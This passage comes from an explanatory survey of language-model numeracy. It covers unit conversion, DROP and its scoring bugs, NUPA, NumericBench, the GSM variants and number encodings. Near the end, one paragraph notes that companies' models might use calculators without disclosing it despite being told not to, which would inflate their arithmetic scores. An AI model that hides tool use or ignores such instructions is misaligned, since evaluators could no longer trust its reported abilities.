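| US dollar | −72% | +1% | −77% | −44% |
| Kilogram | −59% | −8% | −33% | −14% |
| Pound | −29% | −9% | −34% | −33% |
| Kilometre | −58% | −4% | −64% | −42% |
| Mile | −73% | −8% | −74% | −50% |

The problem also occurs with common units. For countries that use kilograms, Llama 3.3 70B scored 57 when it gave food prices per kilogram but 29 when it gave them per pound.

To answer one of these questions, such as Germany's GDP per person in Eritrean nakfa, a model has to recall the figure in dollars, recall the exchange rate and multiply. Because models multiply poorly when they answer directly, Bui and colleagues also asked for the steps one at a time and inserted each answer into the next question. The large models then did almost as well in other currencies as in dollars, so they must have known most of the exchange rates. The small models still lost 31%, which suggests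 that they did not know the rates or could not apply them.

For the large models, an answer in another currency cost about four times as much when the model wrote out its working. Bui and colleagues object that this puts the extra cost on people whose currency or units are rare in the training data, many of whom live in poorer countries. They acknowledge that a conversion tool could do the same job more cheaply, but they expect people to ask a chatbot anyway.

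### Changing the unit partway through

Written working helps with conversion, but a change of unit within the working can lead a model to a wrong answer. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the beginning of a solution to a school word problem and had them finish it. In some versions, the solution switched units unnecessarily. For example, a jogger's total of 240 minutes appeared as 14,400 seconds, although the question asked for hours. The two amounts are equal, so the model only had to convert from seconds instead of minutes.

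Average accuracy fell from 94.8% to 86.2% after a unit change. A false calculation in the same place, such as 3 + 4 = 8, lowered it by 18 percentage points. Most of the drops after a unit change were small, and each model was tested on only 100 problems of this kind. Aravindan and Kejriwal mark only two as statistically significant, Ministral 3B's drop from 83% to 50% and GPT-4o-mini's from 97% to 77%.

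One of GPT-4o-mini's errors resembles Mistral's. The question asked how many minutes it takes to wash 64 windows if every four take 10 minutes, and the given solution stated the total as 9,600 seconds. GPT-4o-mini correctly calculated 160 minutes, but then converted it back to seconds and answered 9600.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the expected answer to a similar problem, but its reasoning was partly wrong. The given solution had correctly converted 3 hours to 10,800 seconds. Claude called that figure incorrect and went back to 180 minutes.

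The average drop probably overstates how often the models misunderstood the units. Aravindan and Kejriwal warn that many of the questions do not specify a unit for the answer. If a question asks only how long something will take, a correct answer in seconds can be marked wrong because the reference answer is in minutes.

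## DROP and arithmetic over a passage of text

Most of the tests described so far give the model the numbers to use. In a news report or an invoice, the reader has to find the relevant numbers among many others and work out from the question what to do with them. DROP (Discrete Reasoning Over Paragraphs) tests this with 96,567 questions, each about a single passage. Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019) wanted to move beyond reading tests that systems could pass by copying the right phrase.

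### What the questions ask

Here is an invented passage of the kind DROP uses:

> In 1861 the harbour town of Ostby had 4,200 residents. A fire in 1874 destroyed 310 houses and left 95 standing. The council rebuilt the north quay in 1876 and the south quay in 1879. Three merchants paid for the work. Dahl gave 900 crowns, Moe 1,250 and Lund 700.

The table gives an invented question of each main type, with the type's share of DROP.

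| Type | Share | Question | Working | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 28.8% | How many more houses did the fire destroy than it left standing? | 310 − 95 | 215 |
| Selection | 19.4% | Which merchant gave 700 crowns, Dahl or Lund? | Find the matching name | Lund |
| Comparison | 18.2% | Which quay did the council rebuild first? | 1876 is before 1879 | The north quay |
| Counting | 16.5% | How many merchants gave more than 800 crowns? | Dahl, Moe | 2 |
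| Addition | 11.7% | How many houses did Ostby have before the fire? | 310 + 95 | 405 |
| Sorting | 11.7% | Who gave the most money? | 1,250 > 900 > 700 | Moe |

The shares come from 350 questions that Dua and colleagues classified by hand. They add up to more than 100% because one question can need several operations. Other arithmetic, such as working with percentages, makes up only 3.2%.

The calculations are easy, but the model has to find the inputs in the passage. The Ostby passage contains 11 numbers, and the subtraction question uses two of them. In DROP, the average question depends on 2.18 separate pieces of the passage, and a fifth of questions need at least three.

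### Writing questions against an adversary

Dua and colleagues took their passages from Wikipedia. They chose mainly history articles and summaries of American football games, and added other passages with at least 20 numbers. They paid crowd workers to write the questions. Each worker saw five passages at a time and wrote at least 12 questions about them.

While workers wrote their questions, an older reading system called BiDAF tried to answer them, and workers could submit only the ones it got wrong. BiDAF answers by copying a stretch of the passage, so asking a question that required a calculation was a good way to make it fail.

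An answer in DROP can be a number, a date, or one or more phrases from the passage or the question. Workers could give a number only if the question named the unit, as in "how many yards". About 66% of the answers in the training set are numbers, and most of the rest are names or other phrases.

Other workers supplied at least two more answers to each question in the development and test sets. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.81 for numbers and 0.62 for phrases.

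### How DROP scores an answer

DROP has two scores. Exact match accepts an answer only if it equals a reference answer after a simple clean-up, such as removing "the". F1 gives partial credit for shared words:

precision = shared words / words in the model's answer

recall = shared words / words in the reference answer

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the reference is "north quay" and the model answers "quay", precision is 1, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.67. If the number in an answer is wrong, F1 is 0 whatever else matches. Without this rule, "406 houses" would get half the credit when the reference answer is "405 houses". How close the wrong number is makes no difference, so 406 and 4,200 both score 0. If a question has several reference answers, the model's answer is scored against the one it matches best.

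### Choosing a sign for every number

The best existing system, BERT, reached an F1 of 32.7% on the test questions. Dua and colleagues answered 560 of these questions themselves and scored 96.4%. BERT could only copy text, so on the development set it scored 70.1% when the answer was a single phrase but 14.8% when it was a number.

Their own system, NAQANet, reached 47.0%. This is the system whose skill at comparison Wallace and colleagues later investigated. It first predicts which of four kinds of answer the question needs: a phrase from the passage, a phrase from the question, a count from 0 to 9, or a sum. For a sum, it gives every number in the passage a sign:

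answer = s₁n₁ + s₂n₂ + …, where each s is +1, −1 or 0

A small network takes the hidden state for each number and assigns a probability to each of the three signs. For the subtraction question about Ostby, the correct signs are +1 for 310, −1 for 95 and 0 for the other nine numbers. Ordinary software then calculates the result, 215. This part of NAQANet produced most of its gain, although it cannot multiply or divide.

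The training data contains the answers but not the signs that produce them, so Dua and colleagues searched for every way to reach the right answer, limiting sums to two numbers, and trained the model to raise their total probability. Some of these methods give the right answer only by coincidence. If the question is how many years passed between the rebuilding of the two quays, training rewards both 1879 − 1876 and a count of 3, although there is nothing to count.

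Dua and colleagues had the same problem with semantic parsers, which translate a question into a formal query. In a sample of 60 questions, the search for queries found one that matched the question's meaning for only 8.

### Scores since 2019

Many later specialised systems kept a similar design. As Zhu, Lei and colleagues explain in *Towards Complex Document Understanding By Discrete Reasoning* (2022), these systems usually predict the type of answer first and then do the arithmetic. General language models need no separate component for each answer type, because they write every answer as text.

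The scores below for GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4.1 come from *simple evals*, OpenAI's public collection of test programs and results. The base model's score comes from the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The last five scores come from *TIDE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested each model on 1,500 DROP questions.

| System | Score | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (2019) | 32.7 | F1 |
| NAQANet (2019) | 47.0 | F1 |
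| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 86.0 | F1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.1 | F1, as reported elsewhere |
| o1 | 90.2 | F1 |
| o3, high reasoning | 89.8 | F1 |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 79.4 | F1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, base model | 88.7 | F1, one solved example |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.7 | Accuracy |
| Qwen-Plus | 81.1 | Accuracy |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.7 | Accuracy |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2 | Accuracy |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 77.9 | Accuracy |

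Chen and colleagues used a different measure and a sample of the questions, and a change in the prompt can also move a score by several points, so the lower scores in 2026 do not mean that models have become worse at reading. Even within one set of results, DROP no longer ranks strong models reliably. In *simple evals*, GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model in its family, scored 82.2 on DROP against 79.4 for GPT-4.1, but 62.3 against 82.1 on a mathematics test. OpenAI described DROP as saturated for its newer models, and stopped adding results to *simple evals* in July 2025.

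Some laboratories still report DROP, mainly for base models. DeepSeek's last three base models score almost the same on it, at 88.2, 88.6 and 88.7, while their scores on a test with long documents rose from 40.2 to 51.5. DROP is more informative about small models. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, includes it among 50 tests of base models and gives scores as far apart as 29.9 and 71.7.

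Laboratories also use different versions of the test. *TuringLLM* (2026) reports exact match on 6,114 of the development questions, with no solved examples in the prompt, so its results are not directly comparable with DeepSeek's.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

Some of the errors that models appear to make on DROP are due to faulty questions or reference answers. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave 250 DROP questions to leading models and checked by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They rejected 41 questions as ambiguous or badly written and corrected the reference answers to six others. One of the six asked how many days a trade fair lasted when it ran from 17 to 22 November. The reference answer was 5, but counting both the first and last day gives 6.

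These faults caused 77% of the models' errors. On the 209 remaining questions, o1 made no mistakes at its high reasoning setting, GPT-4o made three or four depending on the version, and Mistral Small made 25. Much of the gap between o1's F1 of 90.2 and a perfect score may therefore come from the answer key and the scoring. The check could have missed questions where every model's answer matched a wrong reference answer.

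Dua and colleagues looked for shortcuts by hiding part of the input from a reading system. It reached an F1 of 8.6% with only the question and 2.3% with only the passage. These low scores suggest that shortcuts give little help on questions whose answer is a phrase, but they are weak evidence about numerical answers because the system could only copy text. A model that can write any number might still do fairly well by guessing small counts. Comparison questions also often name both options, so a guess between them has an even chance of being right.

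Newer models have probably been trained on some of DROP, because its passages come from Wikipedia and its training and development questions have been online with their answers since 2019. A model that has memorized an answer can give it without finding or combining the numbers in the passage, but it is unclear how much this raises the scores.

### Why a leaderboard dropped the test

In late 2023, Hugging Face added DROP to its *Open LLM Leaderboard*, a public ranking of open language models. The great majority of models scored below 10 out of 100, including some that did well on other tests. Hugging Face and outside researchers traced the low scores to the scoring program.

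The program converts numbers to decimals before comparing them, so 10 becomes 10.0, but it did not separate words at line breaks. If a model answered 10, started a new line and kept writing, the program did not convert the 10 because it did not recognise it as a number. It then compared "10" with "10.0" as words and found no match.

The program also cut off each model's output at the first full stop, so an answer of 12.25 became 12, and no model got any decimal answer right. Good models lost further marks because they imitated the solved examples in the prompt and began another passage after their answer. The output then ran to the first full stop in that passage, and F1 penalised the extra words.

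When Hugging Face cut the saved outputs at the first line break instead, the new scores agreed much better with the models' results on other tests. This could not restore the missing decimals, and correcting the scores properly meant rerunning more than half the examples. The program had closely followed DROP's official scoring code, so the leaderboard was not solely at fault. Hugging Face removed DROP until someone produced a new version of the scoring.

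### Reading, choosing and calculating

A wrong answer on DROP can come from reading the passage, choosing the operation or doing the arithmetic, and the score does not distinguish between them. For the number of houses in Ostby before the fire, all three of these answers score 0:

| Answer | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| 2,184 | Reading: the model adds the year 1874 to 310 |
| 215 | Operation: it subtracts 95 from 310 |
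| 305 | Arithmetic: it adds 310 and 95 but loses the carry |

Real errors are often harder to explain. Vendrow and colleagues give a question about a football game in which one team scored 21 points in the second half, from three touchdowns with extra points. Gemini 1.5 Flash answered 33, which was that team's final score, so it probably picked the wrong number. GPT-4o mini answered 18, which is what three touchdowns are worth without the extra points. Mistral Large answered 19, which could be a failed calculation or the team's score after the third quarter.

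For arithmetic questions, NAQANet chooses which numbers in the passage to add or subtract, and software does the calculation. One passage described a 15-year war that began in 1683, and the question asked when it ended. NAQANet answered 1668 because it subtracted 15 from 1683 instead of adding it. Dua and colleagues found that 51% of a sample of its errors were on questions that needed arithmetic. A calculator would not have fixed these errors, since software already did the sums.

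A model can also understand the passage but answer a different question from the one asked. When Vendrow and colleagues asked which of two events happened second, several models worked out the right order and then named the first event. On 100 new questions of this form, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small each failed more than 85% of the time, while guessing would fail only half the time.

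Chen and colleagues tried to make the total score more informative by sorting questions into groups on which models behave differently. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 differed by only 0.7 points overall, but GPT-5.4 did 41.2 points worse on calculations with large numbers and better at picking out people and places. The large-number gap may be exaggerated, because a method that looks for contrasts between models can inflate the largest one. The group may also have been small, since a difference of 7 questions out of 17 would produce a gap of 41.2 points. The groups describe what a question requires, not why a model got it wrong, and a model can fail a large-number question by misreading it.

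### Tables and documents

Zhu and colleagues built TAT-DQA, a set of 16,558 questions about 2,758 documents from company financial reports. Each document is up to three pages long and contains both tables and text, some of it irrelevant to the question. About 42% of the questions require arithmetic, which can include multiplication and division.

The model must also apply the table's scale. In one example, the table is in millions and the two costs to add are 1,320 and 1,731, so the answer is 3,051,000,000. A model that picks the right cells and adds them correctly but doesn't apply the scale will answer 3,051, which is wrong by a factor of a million.

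Unlike DROP, TAT-DQA records the calculation behind each numerical answer. Researchers can compare this calculation with a model's working to see whether the model used the wrong numbers or made an arithmetic error.

A newer test, *SPARTA* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026), has questions that require combining text and tables over several steps. According to the summary on OpenTrain, it is a response to earlier tests, which were small, contained errors and seldom had questions that needed more than two steps.

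On simpler table questions, the leading models of early 2025 were close to perfect. Vendrow and colleagues also cleaned up part of TabFact, a 2019 test in which a model judges whether a statement about a table is true. On 173 questions, o1 made no errors, the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet made one, GPT-4o mini made 14 and Gemini 1.5 Flash made 17.

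## Benchmarks that isolate number skills

School word problems and DROP questions both test several skills at once. *Number Cookbook* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from GSM8K in which Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model must find how many she sold altogether. The model has to infer from the story that it should halve 48 and add the result to 48, then calculate 24 and 72 correctly. If the answer is wrong, the score does not show whether the model chose the wrong operations or miscalculated.

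The numbers in such problems are also unusually easy. In *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025) found that numbers below 1,000 make up 94.9% of the values in GSM8K and about 98% in two other popular collections, SVAMP and MATH. A model can do well on all three and still be poor at handling long numbers. Researchers have therefore built tests that need almost no reading, and others that keep a familiar problem and change only its numbers.

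### The NUPA test

Yang and colleagues' NUPA test (short for "number understanding and processing ability") measures elementary number skills with 17 tasks from Chinese school curricula. Ni used it to compare frontier models.

| Group | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Addition, subtraction, multiplication, exact division, whole-number division, remainder | 3/8 + 2/5 = 31/40 |
| Comparison | Larger number, smaller number | Larger of 3/5 and 3/8: 3/5 |
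| Digits | Larger digit at each position, smaller digit at each position, addition without carrying, digit at a given position, number of digits, count of one digit | 12345 and 34567 added without carrying: 46802 |
| Conversion | To a decimal, to scientific notation, to a given number of significant figures | 9/5 = 1.8 |

The test covers whole numbers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation. Some tasks don't apply to every notation (a fraction has no third digit, for example), so there are 41 combinations of task and notation. Each combination has 1,000 questions per number length, up to 20 digits for the harder tasks and 100 for the easier ones. A typical question is "Add two numbers: 744 + 543 =", and the model must answer directly, without tools.

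GPT-4o, the strongest model Yang and colleagues tested, added short numbers well but got worse quickly as they grew longer. These are its approximate scores:

| Digits in the longer number | Adding whole numbers | Adding decimals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Nearly 100% | 90% |
| 5 to 8 | 80% | 60% |
| 9 to 14 | 40% | 15% |
| 15 to 20 | 15% | Below 5% |

With fractions and scientific notation, even the better models averaged below 20% on the shortest numbers. The number of steps may contribute to this, along with the unfamiliar notation. To add two fractions, a model has to find a common denominator, convert both, add them and simplify the result without writing out the intermediate steps.

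GPT-4o also had trouble finding the digit at a given position. In numbers of 61 to 100 digits, it succeeded only 20% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Models were better at choosing the larger of two numbers when both had the same length and began with the same digits. A person would find numbers of different lengths easier, because the longer whole number is always larger. Yang and colleagues suggest that models compare digit by digit and make poor use of length, which fits Levy and Geva's findings on Llama.

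NUPA scores from different papers may not be comparable. For example, Dutulescu and colleagues left out the digit tasks and used numbers of at most seven digits.

### One wrong answer under three scores

NUPA has three scores: exact match, digit match and length error. Suppose that a model has to add 93.81 and 9.976, which makes 103.786, and answers 13.78. To compare the digits, the scoring program lines up the decimal points:

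| | Hundreds | Tens | Units | Tenths | Hundredths | Thousandths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Model's answer | missing | 1 | 3 | 7 | 8 | missing |
| Match | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Exact match is 0. Digit match is 3 out of 6, or 50%. The length error is 2, because the answer is one digit short before the decimal point and one short after it.

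Digit match gives every digit position equal weight. If the correct answer is 103.786, the answers 103.785 and 203.786 both score 83%, although the first is off by 0.001 and the second by 100. If the correct answer is 1000 and the model writes 999, digit match is 0%. The score that Kreitner and colleagues used depends instead on how close the answer is in value.

The choice of metric can change which model ranks higher. When Ni ran the test on numbers of the usual length, Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than GPT-5.4 on exact match (82.2% to 76.6%) but lower on digit match (88.2% to 89.5%).

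Together, digit match and length error help to show whether a model gets the digits or the length of an answer wrong. When GPT-4o added long whole numbers, its answers had about the right length but many wrong digits. When models had to pick the larger of two very long decimals, their answers were off by 30 to 60 digits in length, so Yang and colleagues conclude that length was the main difficulty in that task.

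### NumericBench

*Exposing Numeracy Gaps* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced NumericBench, which places numbers in lists and tables of real data. The paper divides numeracy into six abilities. One is arithmetic on pairs of numbers, and the table lists the other five with GPT-4o's scores.

| Ability | Data | Example question | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Number lists, share prices, weather | On which date did the closing price first reach 61.76 yuan? | 15–42% |
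| Comparison | The same | Which position from 20 to 80 in the list holds the smallest number? | 31–64% |
| Summary | The same | On how many days was the closing price above the opening price? | 12–17% |
| Logical reasoning | Number sequences | What is the next number? | 15% |
| Number recognition | Strings of letters and digits | How many numbers are in effV2x98o7Lo? (Three) | 4–18% |

All but the last kind of question have eight answer options, so random guessing would score 12.5% on them. GPT-4o scored barely higher than that on summary questions. Three undergraduates answered every question correctly except on the sequences, where they scored 52.6%.

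Li and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to models treating numbers as pieces of text rather than magnitudes. But the share-price and weather questions average more than 27,000 tokens each, so they also test whether a model can handle a very long input. Models generally did better on shorter inputs and worse when Li and colleagues added irrelevant columns. Some questions also take many steps and test more than one basic skill. To find the average position of the 30 largest numbers in a list, a model has to rank the numbers, look up 30 positions and calculate a mean.

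On the arithmetic questions, models did about equally well at addition, subtraction and division but very badly at multiplication. The scoring rule may explain part of the gap. Li and colleagues set the answers to two decimal places, and the two operands in each question have equally many digits before the decimal point. A quotient therefore lies between 0.1 and 10 and needs at most three correct digits, while the product of two six-digit numbers needs 13 or 14. Kreitner and colleagues scored multiplication and division on up to 15 digits and found them about equally hard for models with little or no reasoning.

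### Numeracy as inference between sentences

*Evaluating Numeracy of Language Models as a Natural Language Inference Task* (Mahendra, Spina and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can judge if a statement follows from given figures, as a person checking a report must. For each of more than 28,000 sentence pairs, the model decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or could be either true or false given the first (neutral).

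For example, "Sam had 9 dimes and his father gave him 7" entails "Sam has 16 dimes now" and contradicts "Sam has 7 dimes now". If the first sentence says only that his father gave him "more dimes", the total is unknown, so the correct label for "Sam has 16 dimes now" is neutral.

Mahendra and colleagues tested 49 open models, each with at most 12 billion parameters, without asking them to show their working. The models included small ones, such as DeBERTa and ALBERT, that earlier researchers had trained to judge sentence pairs. The table gives the highest score for each skill among the best models of each family. The F1 score is averaged over the labels and has a maximum of 1.

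| Skill | Example | Highest F1 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 9 dimes and 7 dimes make 16 | 0.634 | Gemma-2-9B |
| "More than" and "less than" | 20 m is less than 80 m | 0.654 | DeBERTa-v3 |
| Comparing two amounts | 1400 crayons are more than 290 | 0.808 | Flan-T5-XXL |
| Digits and words | 16 is sixteen | 0.978 | DeBERTa-v3 |
| Units | 40 mm is 4 cm | 0.905 | ALBERT |

Large language models clearly outperformed small ones only in arithmetic, and models trained for mathematics had no general advantage in the other skills. The comparison somewhat favours the small models, because they had been trained on this kind of judgement while the large ones were given only an instruction.

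Models were worst at recognising when there was too little information. On the "more than" and "less than" questions, most identified fewer than 30% of these neutral cases, and two mathematics models identified none. When Mahendra and colleagues put the same numbers into different stories, accuracy varied more between stories than between sets of numbers.

Some labels are debatable. Mahendra and colleagues count "Charles travelled for 2 hours" as contradicting "Charles travelled for three hours", but they acknowledge that some people would say anyone who travelled for three hours also travelled for two.

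### Changing the numbers in school problems

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with replaceable names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the same 100-question test. The new numbers stayed close to the original range, and the models could write out their working.

Of 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B but larger for models such as Gemma 2 9B. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. Scores also varied between versions, by more than 12 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that models imitate solutions from their training data instead of reasoning.

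The variation is weak evidence for that conclusion. If a model has probability p of answering each of n questions correctly, independently of the others, its score will vary with

standard deviation = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For p = 0.8 and n = 100, the standard deviation is 4 percentage points, and the best and worst of 50 test scores would typically be about 18 points apart. The real spread should be smaller because some questions are easier than others, but gaps of 12 or 15 points are not surprising. A model that averages 80% would get the same score every time only if it always made exactly 20 mistakes, for example by failing the same 20 problems.

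Chance could also explain a small drop in one model. It is a less convincing explanation for 21 models, but their results are not independent because they all answered the same 100 original questions. If the original numbers happened to be easier to calculate with, most models would do better on them even without having seen the answers.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also made problems harder by adding conditions. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. Cutting the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes changes the answer to $24, and adding a 25% discount on bills above $10 changes it to $18. Accuracy fell with each added condition, though each also requires more arithmetic.

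### Irrelevant information

GSM-NoOp, a variant of GSM-Symbolic, adds an irrelevant remark to each word problem. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

All the models did worse on problems that contained a distracting remark. Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by more than 65%, and that of o1-preview, a reasoning model, also fell significantly. Including eight solved versions of the same problem, without the remark, in the prompt usually did not help.

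This is stronger evidence of a weakness than the small drops on GSM-Symbolic, but the weakness is in choosing which numbers to use, since the models calculated 88 − 5 and 44 + 58 + 83 correctly. School problems rarely contain unnecessary numbers, so a model trained on them may learn to use every number in a problem.

### GSM-Ranges

Shrestha and colleagues tested much larger numbers with GSM-Ranges. They took 100 GSM8K problems with small whole numbers and created versions at six levels of number size. The first level keeps the number of digits the same, the second uses numbers from 100 to 1,000, and the sixth uses numbers from 1 million to 10 million. Each level has 5,000 problems.

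In one original problem, Judy teaches 5 dance classes on each weekday and 8 on Saturday, with 15 students per class who pay $15 each, so she earns $7,425 a week. The sixth-level version requires the same steps, but Judy teaches 3,124,213 classes on each weekday and 7,832,129 on Saturday, with 25 students per class who pay $35 each, so she earns $20,521,544,750.

Shrestha and colleagues separated faulty reasoning from faulty arithmetic by having GPT-4o translate each wrong solution into a short program. If the program gave the right answer, the tested model had only miscalculated or miscopied a number; otherwise, they counted a logical error. The logical error rate is therefore roughly the error rate the tested model would have with a perfect calculator. They checked 200 classifications by hand and found 197 correct.

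Logical errors increased with the size of the numbers in eight of the nine models. From the first level to the sixth, the rate rose by 14 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B, 10 in WizardMath 7B and about 4 in GPT-3.5 Turbo. It hardly changed in GPT-4o. Shrestha and colleagues suspect that the models' mathematical training data contained few large numbers. But large numbers can also make a problem's story implausible, as with three million dance classes a day, and the test cannot show whether the size of the numbers or the story caused the errors.

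### Results for newer models

Ni ran three of these benchmarks on newer models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with Gemini 3 at its minimal and high thinking levels. "Longer numbers" means numbers longer than NUPA's usual length.

| Test | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3, minimal | Gemini 3, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUPA, usual length | 76.6 | 82.2 | 92.5 | 86.4 |
| NUPA, longer numbers | 40.2 | 50.0 | 63.4 | 85.0 |
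| NumericBench, arithmetic | 84.2 | 71.0 | 77.0 | 77.2 |
| NumericBench, number lists | 98.3 | 33.9 | 66.3 | 69.2 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 96.8 | 75.7 | 26.4 | 78.2 |
| GSM-Symbolic, one added condition | 94.3 | 85.5 | 10.5 | 56.3 |

Several of the low scores are hard to believe. Claude did better on the harder version of GSM-Symbolic than on the easier one. Gemini got only 26.4% of school problems right at its minimal reasoning level, although Ni says that frontier models exceed 95% on the original GSM8K. Ni attributes this drop to the lack of extended reasoning. An error in extracting the answers or a limit on their length seems more likely, but this is difficult to check because Ni reports neither the number of questions nor the rule for extracting answers.

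Scoring faults more often mark right answers wrong than wrong answers right, so high scores are more informative than low ones. GPT-5.4's 96.8% shows that new numbers in familiar problems are no longer a serious obstacle for at least one frontier model. Ni did not run GSM-NoOp, GSM-Ranges or Mahendra and colleagues' test, so this comparison does not show how the same models handle irrelevant information or numbers in the millions.

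The next table compares the benchmarks. The last column gives a leading result from the newest models in the studies above, and the study's year.

| Benchmark | Skill | Number range | Notation | Working and tools | Scoring | Leading result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUPA | Elementary operations | Up to 20 or 100 digits | Whole numbers, decimals, fractions, scientific | Direct answer, no tools | Exact match, digit match, length error | Gemini 3, high: 85.0% on longer numbers (2026) |
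| NumericBench | Finding and using numbers in data | Arithmetic: up to 6 digits before the point | Whole numbers, decimals | Not specified | Eight options, exact count or two decimals | GPT-5.4: 84.2% on arithmetic (2026) |
| Mahendra and colleagues | Judging statements with numbers | Mostly everyday numbers | Digits, words, units | No working requested | Accuracy and F1 | Gemma-2-9B: F1 of 0.634 on arithmetic (2025) |
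| GSM-Symbolic | Word problems with new numbers | Close to GSM8K | Mostly whole numbers | Written working | Final answer | GPT-5.4: 96.8% (2026) |
| GSM-NoOp | Ignoring irrelevant information | Close to GSM8K | Mostly whole numbers | Written working | Final answer | o1-preview: significant drop (2024) |
| GSM-Ranges | Word problems with large numbers | Up to 10 million | Whole numbers | Written working | Final answer and type of error | GPT-4o: almost no rise in logical errors (2025) |

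### How a score can mislead

A model may score well on GSM8K from memory, because the questions and answers are public and may have been in its training data. Shrestha and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing the original problems with their first level, which uses new numbers of the same length. Gemma 2 2B's logical error rate was 6 percentage points higher on the new numbers, but the rates for Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3 Mini were 2 points lower. There were only 100 original questions, so each point is a single question. Changing the numbers stops a model from reusing a remembered answer, but it can still reuse a remembered method because every version of a template has the same steps.

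Undisclosed tool use can make a model look better at arithmetic than it is. Like Kreitner and colleagues, Yang and colleagues could tell a company's model not to use tools but could not check whether it complied. GPT-5.4's score fell from 76.6% to 40.2% on longer numbers, which suggests that it was not using a calculator consistently, since a calculator is as reliable with 15 digits as with 5.

The scoring rule can also accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. If a correct quotient is 0.1249, a rule that checks two decimal places will also accept 0.1151, which is 8% too low, because both round to 0.12. Exact match can reject an answer equal to the reference. NUPA requires fractions in their simplest form, so 62/80 counts as wrong when the reference answer is 31/40. For whole-number questions, its program takes the first run of digits after the equals sign as the answer. If a model writes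 1,287 despite the instruction to leave out commas, the program will read the answer as 1. Atta-Duncan's scoring program had a similar fault with scientific notation, so it rejected hundreds of correct answers.

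## Changes to encoding and training meant to improve numeracy

Some proposals for improving numeracy change how numbers are encoded, by marking each digit's position, representing each number as a single token, or adding information about a number's value to its ordinary tokens. Others change the training loss or build a calculator into the network. Most of the evidence comes from small models trained from scratch.

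### Marking each digit's position

A transformer normally numbers its input tokens from start to end. If it reads 467 + 533 with the units first, as 764 + 335, the two units digits are the first and fifth tokens. The model has to learn that the digits in these positions have the same place value, and the pairing changes whenever the first number gets longer. One earlier fix put a letter before each digit to mark its place, but this doubled the length of the answer.

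McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, introduce "Abacus embeddings", which restart the position count at each number. When two numbers are added, their units digits get the same learned vector for position 1, and their tens digits get the one for position 2. During training, the count starts at a random point from 1 to 100, so the model also learns vectors for positions it will only need in much longer numbers. The aim is length generalisation, or staying correct on numbers longer than those in training.

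Abacus embeddings were tested in 16-layer transformers trained for one day on a single GPU, using sums of numbers with up to 20 digits. On longer sums, with numbers of up to 100 digits, a standard network reached 92.9% accuracy, and a network that reused the same layers several times and received the input again at each step reached 99.1%. The models could still add 120-digit numbers, which is about the highest digit position used in training. The method depends on writing the units first, because otherwise a digit's position from the start of a number does not determine its place value.

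Yang and colleagues tested simpler changes on a wider range of tasks from their NUPA benchmark. In models with 0.9 billion parameters, single-digit tokens worked better than groups of two or three digits, even when the groups were aligned from the right. Larger groups did no better in a model with 3 billion parameters. Reversing the digits and padding numbers with leading zeros each helped with longer sums, but combining them added little. They conclude that both changes work mainly by lining up the digits, and that reversal does little to make carrying easier.

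Researchers found a trade-off between learning quickly and coping with longer numbers. After training on a million examples, a model using the common rotary method of marking positions got 97% of the digits right in eight-digit sums, compared with 78% for a model with no position information and 23% for one using a method called ALiBi. But the last two did better on numbers longer than those in training.

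### One token per number

The number 12345.6789 takes ten tokens if each digit is separate and five if the tokenizer groups digits in threes. A single-token encoding instead represents the number as one vector computed from its value.

*xVal* (Golkar, Pettee and colleagues, 2023) replaces every number with the same token and multiplies that token's learned vector by the number's value. So the vector for 2.5 points in the same direction as the vector for 1 but is two and a half times as long. When the model has to produce a number, a separate output layer gives the value directly.

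xVal suits scientific data, where a small change in the input usually causes a small change in the output. In a test of forecasting temperatures at weather stations, it had a mean squared error of 0.0043, compared with 0.0045 for the best of four token-based encodings. It also took 9 hours to train on the same number of examples, compared with 19. Models that predicted the digits and the power of ten separately sometimes gave 0.1 when the right value was close to 1, because they combined the most common digits in the data with the most common power of ten.

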